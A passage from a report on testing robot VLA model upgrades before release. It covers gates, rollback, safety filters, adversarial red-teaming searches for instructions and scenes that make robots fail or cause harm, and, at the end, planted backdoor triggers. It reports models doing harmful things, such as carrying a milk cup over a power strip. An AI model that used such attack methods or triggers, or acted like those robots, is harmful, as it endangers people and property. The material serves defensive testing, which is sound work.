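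To test rollback, the researchers disturbed upgraded skills with sensor noise, slower actuators, unfamiliar object positions, or all three at once. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of 240 attempts (the paper's abstract gives 79.8%). The rate hardly varied with the type of disturbance.

A failure rate of one in five is high for a final safeguard, and the simulator made recovery easier by restoring the earlier state instantly. A real arm might be holding a jar over the edge of a box when the alarm comes. It needs a safe way to put the jar down before any software changes. The developer should test that procedure on the robot together with version 2.4, because an unrehearsed return to version 2.3 shouldn't count as a safeguard.

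### Thirty episodes and a ten per cent band

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues ran a simpler gate on skills learned by trial and error. The simulated robot used two arms to put a peg in a hole. In each of four runs, they trained the skills for 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the new candidate with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to all its weights.

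The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 fresh episodes each. It promoted the candidate if its average reward, a running score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The gate used reward instead of success rate because the robot completed this task too rarely for success rate to show the damage.

The gate rejected all 12 damaged candidates. According to the paper, this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had calibrated the noise to push the loss well past 10%. The measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%. Without a gate, the damaged versions went into use and reward dropped by 14.5% on average, usually for about one round.

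The gate also refused nine of the 40 undamaged candidates (22.5%), all from two of the four runs. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can make a skill worse, but the researchers had no independent measure of which candidates were good.

This rule makes no allowance for chance, so a candidate that is truly 10% worse than the incumbent passes about half the time. In a no-worse test with the same margin, the same candidate would pass at most 5% of the time. The experiment contains no planted losses between 5% and 15%, where the choice of rule matters most.

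In a separate set of runs, the researchers installed every candidate and had the software restore the previous version whenever reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This rollback rule caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never removed an undamaged one. The three it missed were all in the same run, with reward drops of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%.

A later test with weaker noise confirmed that the detector misses any loss smaller than its threshold. If the warehouse used the same rule on success rates, a fall from 90% to 80% would not trigger it, because that is a relative drop of only 11%. At 10,000 picks a week, that would mean 1,000 more failures without an alarm. A rollback rule can catch a sudden collapse but can't make up for a weak test before release.

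### A safety filter that stopped the robot

In the same paper, Qin and colleagues built a safety filter that screened every action for excessive speed, movement out of the workspace, entry into a forbidden zone and excessive force. They tested it by injecting unsafe commands in 50 episodes per task with the filter on and 50 with it off. The filter removed between 98.2% and 100% of violations on five one-armed tasks, but only 34.9% on the two-armed task, because it tracked just one of the arms.

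With the filter on, the robot completed no tasks. The forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace, and the software widened it by 8 cm on every side, making a square 26 cm across. Whenever the hand was inside this square, the filter replaced the entire command with zeros. This happened on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, so the robot broke few rules because it barely moved.

In an earlier test, a second error made the filter treat the hand's position as the centre of the forbidden zone at every step, so it blocked every action. The filter still looked nearly perfect because the test recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task.

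The experiment gives only weak evidence of how much the filter reduced task success. The robot never completed five of the six tasks even without the filter, and four of those five used untrained skills. On the sixth, success fell from 2% to zero, a difference of one episode in 50. The share of commands that the filter discarded is much stronger evidence.

If version 2.4 had a filter like this one, it would break no jars in 300 test picks, and the 95% upper bound on its breakage rate would be 1.0%. A gate that measured only breakages would therefore approve a robot that never picks anything up. A gate that measured only completed picks would miss the breakages instead. In the upgrade experiment, installing every candidate produced the highest success rate but also by far the most violations.

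The developer should therefore measure completed picks and breakages on the same episodes. Version 2.4 should pass the no-worse test on completed picks and stay under the limit on breakages. That limit should apply only to jars the robot handled. If a cautious version declines half the jars, one breakage in 200 attempts is one in every 100 jars handled.

Qin and colleagues propose two simple checks that would have exposed their errors. One runs a movement known to be good through the filter and confirms that the filter allows it. The other compares the position the filter receives with the position the robot reports. The warehouse could run both checks on recordings of version 2.3's successful picks before version 2.4 moves the arm.

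### How large a gain has to be

In Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, AI agents run the rounds of training and testing without a person supervising each one. The gate decides when a new checkpoint replaces the best one so far. Yu first adjusts each success rate by adding one success and one failure to the results, which makes the calculation more reliable with few episodes. With k successes in n episodes, the adjusted rates and the half-width w of the uncertainty in their difference are

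p̃ = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

w = 1.96 × √{ p̃_old(1 − p̃_old) / (n_old + 2) + p̃_new(1 − p̃_new) / (n_new + 2) }

The gate promotes a checkpoint outright if its observed success rate is at least 1.5w higher. A smaller gain leads to a confirmation test in which both checkpoints attempt the same episodes.

Suppose the old checkpoint succeeds in 46 of 100 episodes and the new one in 54. The adjusted rates are 47/102 and 55/102, or 46.1% and 53.9%, which gives

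w = 1.96 × √(0.00244 + 0.00244) = 0.137

The half-width is about 13.7 points and the promotion threshold is about 20.5 points. The observed gain of 8 points is far below that threshold, so the new checkpoint has to go through confirmation. Against an incumbent with 46 successes, a candidate needs 67 to be promoted without confirmation.

Yu adopted this caution after a failure. In an earlier training campaign with SmolVLA, a small VLA, the system promoted a checkpoint that had scored 63%, 8 points above the starting model. No later round beat it. In repeated tests totaling 1,200 episodes, the same checkpoint succeeded 56.5% of the time. Yu calculated that the highest of 27 such noisy scores would overstate the true success rate by 9.8 points on average.

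Yu then simulated two policies that both succeed 56.5% of the time and counted how often each rule wrongly promoted one over the other. The first two rules below use a single check of the results, after 100 episodes per policy. The others allow a check after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200.

| Rule | False promotions | Chance of promoting a policy that is 8 points better |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 1.5w | 0.2% | Not reported |
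| Gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% |
| Ordinary paired test, repeated at every check | 16.1% | Not reported |
| Betting test, like N-SCORE | 0.3% | 61% |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | 0.7% | 86% |

Repeating an ordinary test tripled its error rate from the nominal 5%. The 1.5w rule rarely makes false promotions, but it misses nearly all moderate improvements. By the usual normal approximation, it would promote a policy that is truly 8 points better only about 4% of the time. The two sequential tests detect such an improvement far more often, but they make slightly more false promotions than the 1.5w rule and need an average of 920 and 700 episodes, respectively, to reach a decision.

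These error rates hold only if both versions face the same conditions. When Yu simulated disturbances that affected only one version, the false promotion rates of the sequential tests rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%. This is another reason to run both versions on the same layouts in random order.

Reusing a random seed doesn't make an episode repeatable. In one control run, Yu tested the same checkpoint again with the same seed, which fixed only the starting positions. The overall success rate was identical, but 22 of the 100 episodes had a different outcome.

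#### The last checkpoint beat the selectors

Yu's system was poor at finding the best policy, which is a different problem from preventing false promotions. Yu tested eight checkpoints from one training run, each in 200 simulated episodes across ten tasks. Each selection method picked a checkpoint using the results from five of the tasks, and Yu judged the choice on the other five.

Taking the last checkpoint without testing gave 60.0% success on the hidden tasks. Testing randomly chosen checkpoints and keeping the best gave 54.4%, and the system's own rules gave between 50.0% and 53.9%. The rule that required a 12-point gain had the lowest success rate. It wrongly promoted a checkpoint in only 0.1% of simulated runs, the fewest of any rule, but it also rejected real improvements and so tended to keep a weaker checkpoint.

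The selectors chose poorly from measured scores because the checkpoints that did best on the visible tasks were not the best on the hidden ones. The warehouse faces a similar risk if it tests on last month's goods. But this result comes from a single training run in which the final checkpoint was the strongest, which is the ideal case for a rule of taking the last one. Yu expects the ranking to reverse for a run that deteriorates late. The finding also concerns the choice among checkpoints during development, so even if the developer submits the last checkpoint as version 2.4, the gate still has to establish that it doesn't drop more jars than version 2.3.

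#### Altered test results

The system originally accepted whatever score its evaluation output contained, and it detected none of the six kinds of tampering that Yu tried on 27 real result files. The replacement, which detected all six, uses a conventional program without a language model to recompute the score from the individual episodes. The program then attaches a code that depends on the score, the checkpoint's digest and the test command, so nobody can move the score to another checkpoint unnoticed.

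The code is an HMAC, which uses the same secret key for creating and checking. That is enough inside one company, but if the developer gave the warehouse the key to check version 2.4's results, the warehouse could also forge them. An ordinary digital signature avoids this because the public key can check signatures but not create them.

### What planted faults can measure

Planting a fault gives researchers a release candidate they know is bad, which real releases rarely provide. A gate that misses an obvious planted fault has a serious weakness, but one that catches it may still miss the faults developers actually introduce.

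The gate's 12 refusals out of 12 are weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the results were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 22%. But they came from only four training runs, and results within a run tend to be similar. If each run counted as one independent result, the upper bound would be 53%.

The type of fault matters more than the number. Noise in every weight resembles a corrupted file more than a bad round of fine-tuning. It damages the whole skill at once, so almost any test will reveal it. Fine-tuning can instead produce a model that performs the new task very well but fails at older ones, as happened with the model that Garg and colleagues trained to stack blocks.

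A developer can learn more by testing its own gate with realistic faults. For the bin-picking robot, these could include a checkpoint fine-tuned without any jar demonstrations, a scaling file from another arm and a package with two camera views swapped. Someone should mix these in with real candidates without telling the testers. To measure wrongful refusals, the developer can resubmit version 2.3 under a new name. It is exactly as good as the incumbent, so any refusal is certainly a mistake, which could not be said of the nine refusals in the skill experiment.

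Researchers who test their own systems also choose the thresholds, the faults and the measures of success. In the upgrade study, the researchers set the thresholds using two harmless and two faulty candidates per skill. They made these candidates in the same way as those in the main test, which favours the gate. The unflattering results in the other two papers deserve more trust, because the researchers had good reason to hope for better ones.

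Qin and colleagues found many of their errors by comparing their system's documentation with its code. According to the documentation, each of the four skills covered one phase of the task. In the code, all four had been trained on the whole task, and a timer switched between them. An outside reader of the original description could not have known this. An independent team should run the released code on a physical robot, with faults chosen by that team, before a warehouse relies on any of these gates.

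### When old test results stay valid

Rerunning every test for every update is expensive, so a developer will want to keep earlier results where nothing relevant has changed. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when this is safe. The study covers ordinary data and machine-learning projects, not robots, but robot developers face the same problem.

Under their rules, a signed test result remains valid for a new candidate only if all of these hold:

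- The signer has authority to sign that kind of result.
- The requirements for the test are the same as when it ran.
- The intended use and setting are the same.
- Every input that the test is declared to depend on has the same digest.
- The result has not expired, and it was a pass.

In tests, a gate that enforces these rules stopped eight of nine kinds of manipulation and error. The nine included results from another deployment and results that a team had signed for its own work. A gate that checked only for validly signed passes and the current rulebook stopped three. No gate stopped the case in which a test depended on an input nobody had declared. When that input changed, all the listed digests still matched.

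To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a step only when its declared inputs change. For each of the 38,083 commits (saved changes), they compared each step's declared inputs with the code and settings it actually used, as far as software could trace them.

| Rule for reusing results | Steps rerun | Commits that reused an outdated result |
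|---|---|---|
| Rerun a step if a declared input changed | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| Also rerun it if any code it imports changed | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if a file that nobody declared changed | 54.7% | 0.4% |

DVC's rule saved a great deal of work, but 31% of the projects reused an outdated result at least once. Model evaluation steps were the most affected, with 4.9% of their reused results outdated, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. Automatically tracing the imported code prevented most of this outdated reuse with very little extra work.

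Many outdated results were harmless. A manual check of 40 cases confirmed an undeclared input in 36, but the change would plausibly have altered the result in only 14. In an attempt to rerun 40 flagged steps, only three ran cleanly enough for a comparison, and one of the three produced a different output.

One of the projects is the software that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, publishes for estimating home values for property tax. In January 2024, a developer changed one line in the script that calculates whether assessments are fair. The project had not declared that script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the project's first 264 commits. After the maintainers declared their scripts that August, the replay found none in the next 141 commits.

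A VLA allows less reuse of test results because all its tasks share the same weights, so any fine-tuning invalidates every earlier result on picking. Reuse is more realistic when the weights stay fixed. If the developer changes nothing in the package except the wording of the bag instruction, the jar results may still hold. Tying each result to the root digest of the whole package is safer, but the developer would then have to discard the jar results too.

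The undeclared inputs to a robot test are often physical conditions, such as gripper pad wear, the angle of a lamp or the brand of jar, which software cannot trace by reading code. Each test record should list these conditions, with an expiry date for those that change over time.

Developers can also rerun a random sample of the tests whose results they reuse. If they rerun 10% at each release and a rerun always exposes an outdated result, the chance of missing a lasting problem through 20 releases is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In the replay, though, rerunning 10% of reused steps and declaring each missing input when it was found reduced outdated reuse by at most 22%, because new undeclared files kept appearing. It worked better to distrust the whole list of inputs after the first discovery and switch to automatic tracing, which reduced outdated reuse by up to 55%.

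Spot checks are harder on a robot because two sets of 50 picks will differ by chance, whereas two runs of a data-processing step usually either match or don't. To detect a 5-point drop in jar-picking success since the old result, the developer would need hundreds of episodes, nearly as many as for a new test.

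## Adversarial testing of robot models before release

A regression test samples the robot's usual work, so it will probably miss a situation that comes up once in ten thousand picks. Suppose a worker leaves a box cutter in a bin of jars. Version 2.4 of the model could pass the regression test on jars and still pick up the cutter and carry it, blade out, to the packing table. Adversarial testers look for such situations.

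### What testers can change

| What changes | Ordinary variation | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | "Take the jar out" in place of "pick up the jar" | Text composed to make the robot misbehave |
| Objects and layout | A taller jar, or a forgotten box cutter | An object placed to cause an accident |
| Lighting and camera | Evening sun, a bumped camera bracket | A light aimed at the camera |
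| Sensor input | A blurred or late image | Altered pixels in the camera stream |
| The request itself | A hurried worker asks for a load the arm can't hold | A request meant to hurt someone |

The warehouse can estimate how often a situation occurs through ordinary variation, but that estimate doesn't help against an attacker, who will repeat whatever works. The tester therefore asks how much access an attack requires. Gong and colleagues sort access into four levels, from none to a full view of the component under attack. Anyone can download π0, so a developer who builds on it should assume that an attacker can study a model closely related to the robot's. Researchers have also used prompts to bypass the safeguards of robots controlled by language models and make the robots behave harmfully.

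Testers also need to count task failure and physical harm separately, because a robot can deliver a jar but knock over the one next to it, or leave the jar in the bin and do no damage. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a review, describes two benchmarks that make this distinction. One reports task reward and safety cost as separate numbers, and the other checks for forbidden states and for steps in a dangerous order.

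### High scores in familiar scenes

Simple changes to test tasks can expose failures before anyone runs a search for them. In LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from Tai's replay experiment, the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction, the task and the background, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test, but some scores fell to zero on the altered tasks. Changes of position and task did the most damage. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts, while the other two models failed every time.

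Zhou and colleagues also replaced an instruction with random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the target object, the gripper still closed where the object had been. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, so the warehouse also needs a control test. If the bin holds a jar and a bag, the tester should ask for each in turn and check that the robot's choice changes.

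These checkpoints were fine-tuned on LIBERO's own narrow demonstrations, so the fine-tuning may explain the collapse more than the underlying models do. Version 2.4 could have the same problem, because the developer fine-tuned it on one warehouse's bins.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) later adopted the benchmark. It runs 200 episodes for each combination of task group and change, and reports results for each kind of change separately. An average would hide whether a policy copes with new colours but fails when someone moves the bowl.

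### Searching for instructions

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong et al., 2024) automates the search for instruction wordings that make a robot fail. The language model GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task name, and writes several sets of instructions for the task. The software keeps the most varied set, and a simulated robot tries each instruction in it. The instructions it fails to carry out go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

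| Robot model and test | Success with the benchmark's instructions | Success with generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, 27 tasks in CALVIN | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser, 18 tasks in RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, picking up a drink can | 76% | 30.8% |

Each round produced 270 instructions for CALVIN. The researchers tested OpenVLA on 100 pairs of instruction and starting scene, and they repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

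The OpenVLA and RLBench results came from the first round, before any feedback from failures, so they reflect the models' sensitivity to new wording more than the power of the search. Even plain rephrasing of the CALVIN instructions by GPT-4o cut success to 66.9%.

Some of the drop may come from bad test instructions. Karnik and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep the instructions faithful to the task. Their list of the hardest instructions includes "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" for the task of pushing an object into a drawer, so a robot that obeyed would be marked as failing. The paper's text, however, assigns the same instruction to the task of opening the drawer, where it would be fair. Another instruction asked OpenVLA to grasp the can but didn't mention lifting it, which success required. A person should read each failed instruction before it counts against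 a candidate.

The researchers also looked for harm, which they defined as objects falling off the table. Objects fell after some neutral instructions, such as one to turn an object slightly in place. The researchers give no rate, but their examples show that a filter for dangerous requests would not prevent all such harm.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them, but the weakness remains to some degree. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLAs still fail on accurate instructions found by a method called Q-DIG.

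### Searching for scenes

Zhao and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and searched over variations of the scene. Their program, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lamp and the colours of the table and reflections. If a change would make the instruction false, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program moves the objects back just far enough to keep it true.

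A search that only maximises failures tends to find one weakness and return to it again and again. Quality-diversity search avoids this by rewarding different failures. At the start of each episode, Q-DEG reads the activity in the model's last hidden layer and compresses it to two numbers, which place the scene in a cell of a 100-by-100 grid. The program then tries to maximise

score = Σ over occupied cells of the highest failure rate found in that cell

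A second scene that affects the model in the same way falls into the same cell and adds nothing unless it causes more failures. The program also guides the search by keeping a slowly rising threshold for each cell and rewarding scenes that exceed it.

The researchers searched for failures of three VLAs in ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each search ran four episodes in each of 800 scenes, for a total of 3,200. They then fine-tuned each model on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes, mixed with some original training data. They had set aside 20% of the scenes for the retest. The table gives success before and after fine-tuning, including results on scenes from a second search that looked for failures without regard to variety.

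| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Set aside from Q-DEG's search | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |
| From the failures-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |

Before the fix, π0.5 failed in 1.6% of standard episodes but in most of the searched scenes. The fix worked well on unseen scenes from the same search but hardly helped on scenes from the other search, and it raised the failure rate on standard tasks to 4.4%. With 500 standard episodes per version, the lower confidence limit on the change in success rate is −4.6 points if the episodes are independent, so the fixed model would just pass a test that allows a drop of up to 5 points. The fixed π0-FAST would fail the same test. Its success rate rose from 29% to 49% on a third set of scenes, made by randomly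 changing the standard ones, but by less than 2 points on the two searched sets in the table.

Q-DEG also scores a scene as zero if all four attempts fail, because such a scene supplies no successful run to learn from. That rule suits training better than release testing. A robot with a true success rate of 40% on a scene has a 13% chance of failing four times in a row. The warehouse should keep scenes where all four attempts fail, after confirming that a person steering the arm can do the task.

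The fix partly carried over to a real arm. In a separate experiment with two bowl-finding tasks and 20 trials per model and task, the model fine-tuned through Q-DEG reached the right bowl more consistently than the other models. A trial succeeded if the gripper arrived around the bowl's rim, so the experiment did not measure lifting.

### Searching for harm

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for damage instead of failure. Its software uses ordinary runs to find where the robot's hand moves and grasps, then adds one hazardous or fragile object to that area. If no harm follows, it shifts the object slightly and tries again, up to ten times. The robot's instruction is harmless and stays the same throughout.

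The software recognises harm that happens in an instant, such as a collision, harm that builds up through repetition, and harm that needs one event to follow another, as when the robot picks up a blade and then moves it somewhere dangerous. Zhang and colleagues combined these three patterns with four kinds of hazard, none of which is contact with a person: damage to goods, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings.

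The tests covered six VLAs in simulation, with ten trials per scene. The searches triggered the intended harm in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA, 95.5% for π0.5, and between 89.9% and 93.2% for the other four models. In most harmful runs, the harm occurred while the robot was working on its task, and in many the robot still completed the task.

A weak robot often fails before it reaches the dangerous part of a task, so OpenVLA's lower figure is not evidence of caution. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks in scenes without the added hazard. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% in those scenes and did harm in 90.5% of the searched cases. If version 2.4 causes fewer harms than version 2.3, the developer should first check that it still picks as many jars.

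The headline rates appear to count searches that succeeded within ten tries. When the researchers reran the finished scenes on the models used to tune them, a single attempt caused the harm 45.9% to 70.5% of the time. For π0.5 the figure was 59.3%, and 87.7% of its scenes caused the harm at least once in five attempts. Scenes tuned on one model also worked on others, often about as well, so scenes collected for version 2.3 of a model are a good starting point for testing version 2.4.

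Some tasks may no longer have been possible. In one of the ten groups of scenes, none of the six models completed the task. Zhang and colleagues explain that the added object drew the models away from the right one. This is plausible, but a completed run by a human operator would show that the task could still be done.

π0 and π0.5 were also tested on a real Franka arm, with a knife near the target or cups in the arm's path. Both set-ups led to harm in more than 80% of runs. Ten trials per task is a small sample for estimating a rate, but the results show that the hazard also exists outside the simulator.

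### Forecasting failures from edited images

Hardware tests are slow, so a developer wants to know which ones to run first. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, forecast failures without moving the robot. An image-editing model takes camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and adds, say, blue light or a person beside the table. A second model discards edits that don't match the request. The software then feeds each edited image to the robot's policy and measures how far the policy's internal activity is from its activity on ordinary images. It flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold, and the forecast is simply

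predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula matches the robot's known performance. If the robot fails in 35% of ordinary episodes, the formula should flag about 35% of ordinary images.

The researchers tested two policies that had learned a single grasping task from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both were diffusion policies, which produce movements from noise as π0.5 does, but neither was a VLA. Each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The researchers made forecasts for twelve changes, using 100 edited images for each. They then ran more than 500 real episodes, with at least 20 per change and policy.

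Changing the table height affected success far more than having a person stand nearby. One policy's success rate fell to about 10% at the new height but barely changed with the person present, and the forecasts had ranked these two changes correctly. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The paper describes these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. Chance alone would produce an average error of only about 9 points in 20 trials, so that description is fair for the first policy but generous for the second.

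The forecasts were still useful for deciding what data to collect. The researchers recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts and trained one policy further on them. Its success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven, and it also improved under other lighting and with other backgrounds.

The method can't predict anything that depends on what the camera doesn't show. For example, a full jar and an empty one may look alike. The software also uses only the first moment of an episode, so it would miss a jar that slips halfway to the box. A learned video simulator could follow the whole episode, though such simulators have biases. For version 2.4, image forecasts can determine the order of the hardware tests but can't replace any of them.

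### Danger that depends on context

A robot can do exactly what someone asked and still cause harm, for example by handing a hot cup to a child. Robotics researchers call the ability to avoid this semantic safety. Google DeepMind released its first ASIMOV datasets for testing it with *Gemini Robotics* (2025), and Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

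- 319 written scenarios, which start from real hospital injury reports. The model has to name the likeliest injury, grade its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help.
- 287 generated videos of accidents in the making, in which the model has to say when someone could last have intervened.
- 164 images with a rule about the robot's body, such as a weight limit. The model has to point to objects it may safely handle.

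Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers removed cases on which the labellers disagreed too much. The benchmark therefore contains few of the ambiguous situations that make such judgments difficult in the workplace.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best models judged the effect of an action correctly only 74% of the time. In the third part, models broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time and made the most errors about what the gripper could hold. The test counts a violation when the model points at a forbidden object, so a model that pointed at nothing would score perfectly, like the safety filter that stopped the robot. When Jindal and colleagues trained a model to break fewer rules, they guarded against this by checking that it could still point accurately.

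These tests are for models that answer questions, so they don't work on a VLA that produces only movements. For version 2.4, they would apply to a planning model that gives the VLA its instructions, if the robot has one.

The developers have since replaced all three models. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026, as its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. This claim compares the model only with the company's own models and doesn't include a violation rate. Newer tests put current models in control of robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions while they controlled a pair of robot arms. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. Each additional model took three to eight hours to evaluate, which is short enough to repeat the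 test for every release.

Refusing an obviously cruel request is easier than recognising danger in an ordinary task. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. These examples don't establish how often such failures happen, but they come from current models, and neither involves an object that a filter would recognise as a weapon.

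Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July to test whether a model chooses correctly when to act, check, ask for help or refuse. According to the review *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark covers decisions under uncertainty and under limits on payload and reach. The review lists other benchmarks for whether a robot intervenes in time, including the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, but notes that they don't measure end-to-end timing on robots. *ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper is promoting its own certification scheme, but the objection is sound. A model that respects a 10 kg limit in the test could still run on an arm whose configuration file gives the wrong limit.

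### From a finding to a release decision

Each finding needs a severity grade before anyone debates whether to fix it. Jindal and colleagues' scale of no injury, minor, moderate and severe is a reasonable basis, although it covers only injuries to people. The developer and the warehouse could extend it to property as follows, setting the rules before testing starts.

| Grade | Example in the warehouse | Effect on the release |
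|---|---|---|
| Severe | The arm carries an exposed blade to where people work | One confirmed case in a plausible scene blocks it |
| Moderate | A jar shatters where a worker may reach in | Blocks it unless a barrier or other measure removes the danger |
| Minor | A jar breaks inside the closed cell | Blocks it if the estimated rate in use exceeds the breakage limit |
| None | The robot leaves the jar in the bin | Doesn't block it, but the no-worse test still applies |

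The threshold for severe cases has to be a single event, because it makes no sense to wait for a statistically significant number of injuries. Much then depends on what counts as "plausible". A box cutter in a bin does, but a chef's knife balanced on a jar lid probably doesn't. Someone from the warehouse should decide, because the developer will be tempted to dismiss awkward findings as implausible.

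Suppose the search finds that version 2.4 picks up box cutters. The developer can retrain the model or add a guard. Zhang and colleagues built a guard for π0. It reads the model's internal activity and halts the arm when the estimated risk is high. On familiar tasks, it cut harmful runs in the searched scenes from 90.9% to 31.4%. On new tasks, it cut them from 98.3% to 46.7% and lowered success in harmless scenes by 10 points. These are large reductions, but a model with these results would still fail both the rule for severe cases and a 5-point margin on completed picks.

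Whatever the fix, the result is a new candidate, version 2.4.1, with a new digest. It needs three kinds of test:

1. The original scene, several times, as with scenes rebuilt from incidents.
2. Fresh scenes of the same kind, with other cutters, bins and positions, which the developer hasn't trained on. Sixty such scenes, drawn at random and tried once each without harm, give the same 4.9% upper bound as 60 clean picks.
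3. A new search against version 2.4.1 with at least the original budget, preferably by a second method. The results for π0.5 show why, since its fix barely helped against the other search.

Testers also have to rerun the ordinary regression test, because fixes can make the model worse at familiar tasks. They then add the original scene and some of the fresh ones to the regression suite.

The developer shouldn't directly use scenes found by search to decide whether version 2.4 is worse than version 2.3. Scenes selected because version 2.4 failed in them are biased against it, and scenes from version 2.3's incident reports are biased in favour of version 2.4. It is fairer to run a search of equal size on each version, then do new runs of both versions on all the scenes found.

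### What a search result says about daily use

A failure rate among searched cases isn't a failure rate in use. To get from one to the other, the warehouse has to know how common each kind of scene is:

harm rate in use = Σ over kinds of scene (share of picks × chance of harm in such a scene)

If one pick in 5,000 involves a stray cutter and version 2.4 does harm in 60% of those, a warehouse making 10,000 picks a week can expect about one incident a week. If only one pick in 500,000 does, it can expect about one every 83 weeks. The search measures only the 60% harm rate. The share of picks that involve a stray cutter has to come from the warehouse's own records, and for very rare scenes that estimate will be little better than a guess.

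An adversarial search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a regression test that finds none. If testers draw 800 scenes at random, they have a 45% chance of never seeing a type of scene that makes up one in a thousand. A directed search may do much better, but each scene it tries depends on earlier results, so the formula for an upper bound on the failure rate no longer applies. Karnik and colleagues accept that their method may not discover every way a robot can fail.

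A count of zero findings can mislead. Zhao and colleagues also sampled scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, and 3,200 episodes with π0-FAST produced no findings. A scene counted as a finding only if the model succeeded in it at least once, and π0-FAST failed so consistently that hardly any scenes qualified. It was the least robust of the three models, but a reader who saw only the count might have thought it was the most robust.

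A report with no findings should therefore state what the testers varied and by how much, what they held constant, how many episodes they ran and what they counted as a finding. The developer can also check the search by running it on a version with known weaknesses. If it doesn't rediscover version 2.3's trouble with clear bags, then finding nothing in version 2.4 is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

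Defenders of red-teaming reply that an incomplete search is still useful because it finds faults that average scores miss, and the evidence supports them. π0.5 scored 98.4% on the standard test, and more episodes on the standard scenes would not have exposed the scenes in which it failed more often than it succeeded. A confirmed failure also counts regardless of how the scenes were sampled. But much of the benefit requires little searching. Zhou and colleagues caused the collapses they reported with changes they had designed by hand, and OpenVLA failed on generated instructions before any refinement. The developer of version 2.4 should start by moving the jars and rewording the requests, then search for failures in the tasks the model still performs reliably.

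The reply is weakest when someone has planted a behaviour that appears only with one particular input, because a search guided by the model's ordinary mistakes has nothing to lead it to that input.

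## Hidden triggers in signed and tested models

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is planted behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular input. Suppose the developer of version 2.4 started from a free base model, and an intruder at the publisher had trained that model to open the gripper early whenever a blue mug is in view. Unaware of this, the developer fine-tunes the model on bag picking and signs the result, so the signature is valid and every digest matches.

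The model will probably pass the regression test too. If a blue mug is in view in one out of every 10,000 picks, a test of 445 episodes has about a 4% chance of including such a pick. Even then, the tester would see one more dropped jar among the roughly 45 failures expected at a 90% success rate, and would have no reason to suspect the mug. Comparing the model with version 2.3 wouldn't help if both came from the same base model, because both would drop the jar when the mug is in view.

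Adversarial testers might try a blue mug by luck. But if the trigger combines an object with a particular word in the instruction, a thousand objects and a thousand words make a million combinations, which one robot would need almost four years to test at two minutes each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which is about software agents, adds that a trigger can also depend on a date or on a stored record that the test environment lacks.

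### What cryptography proves

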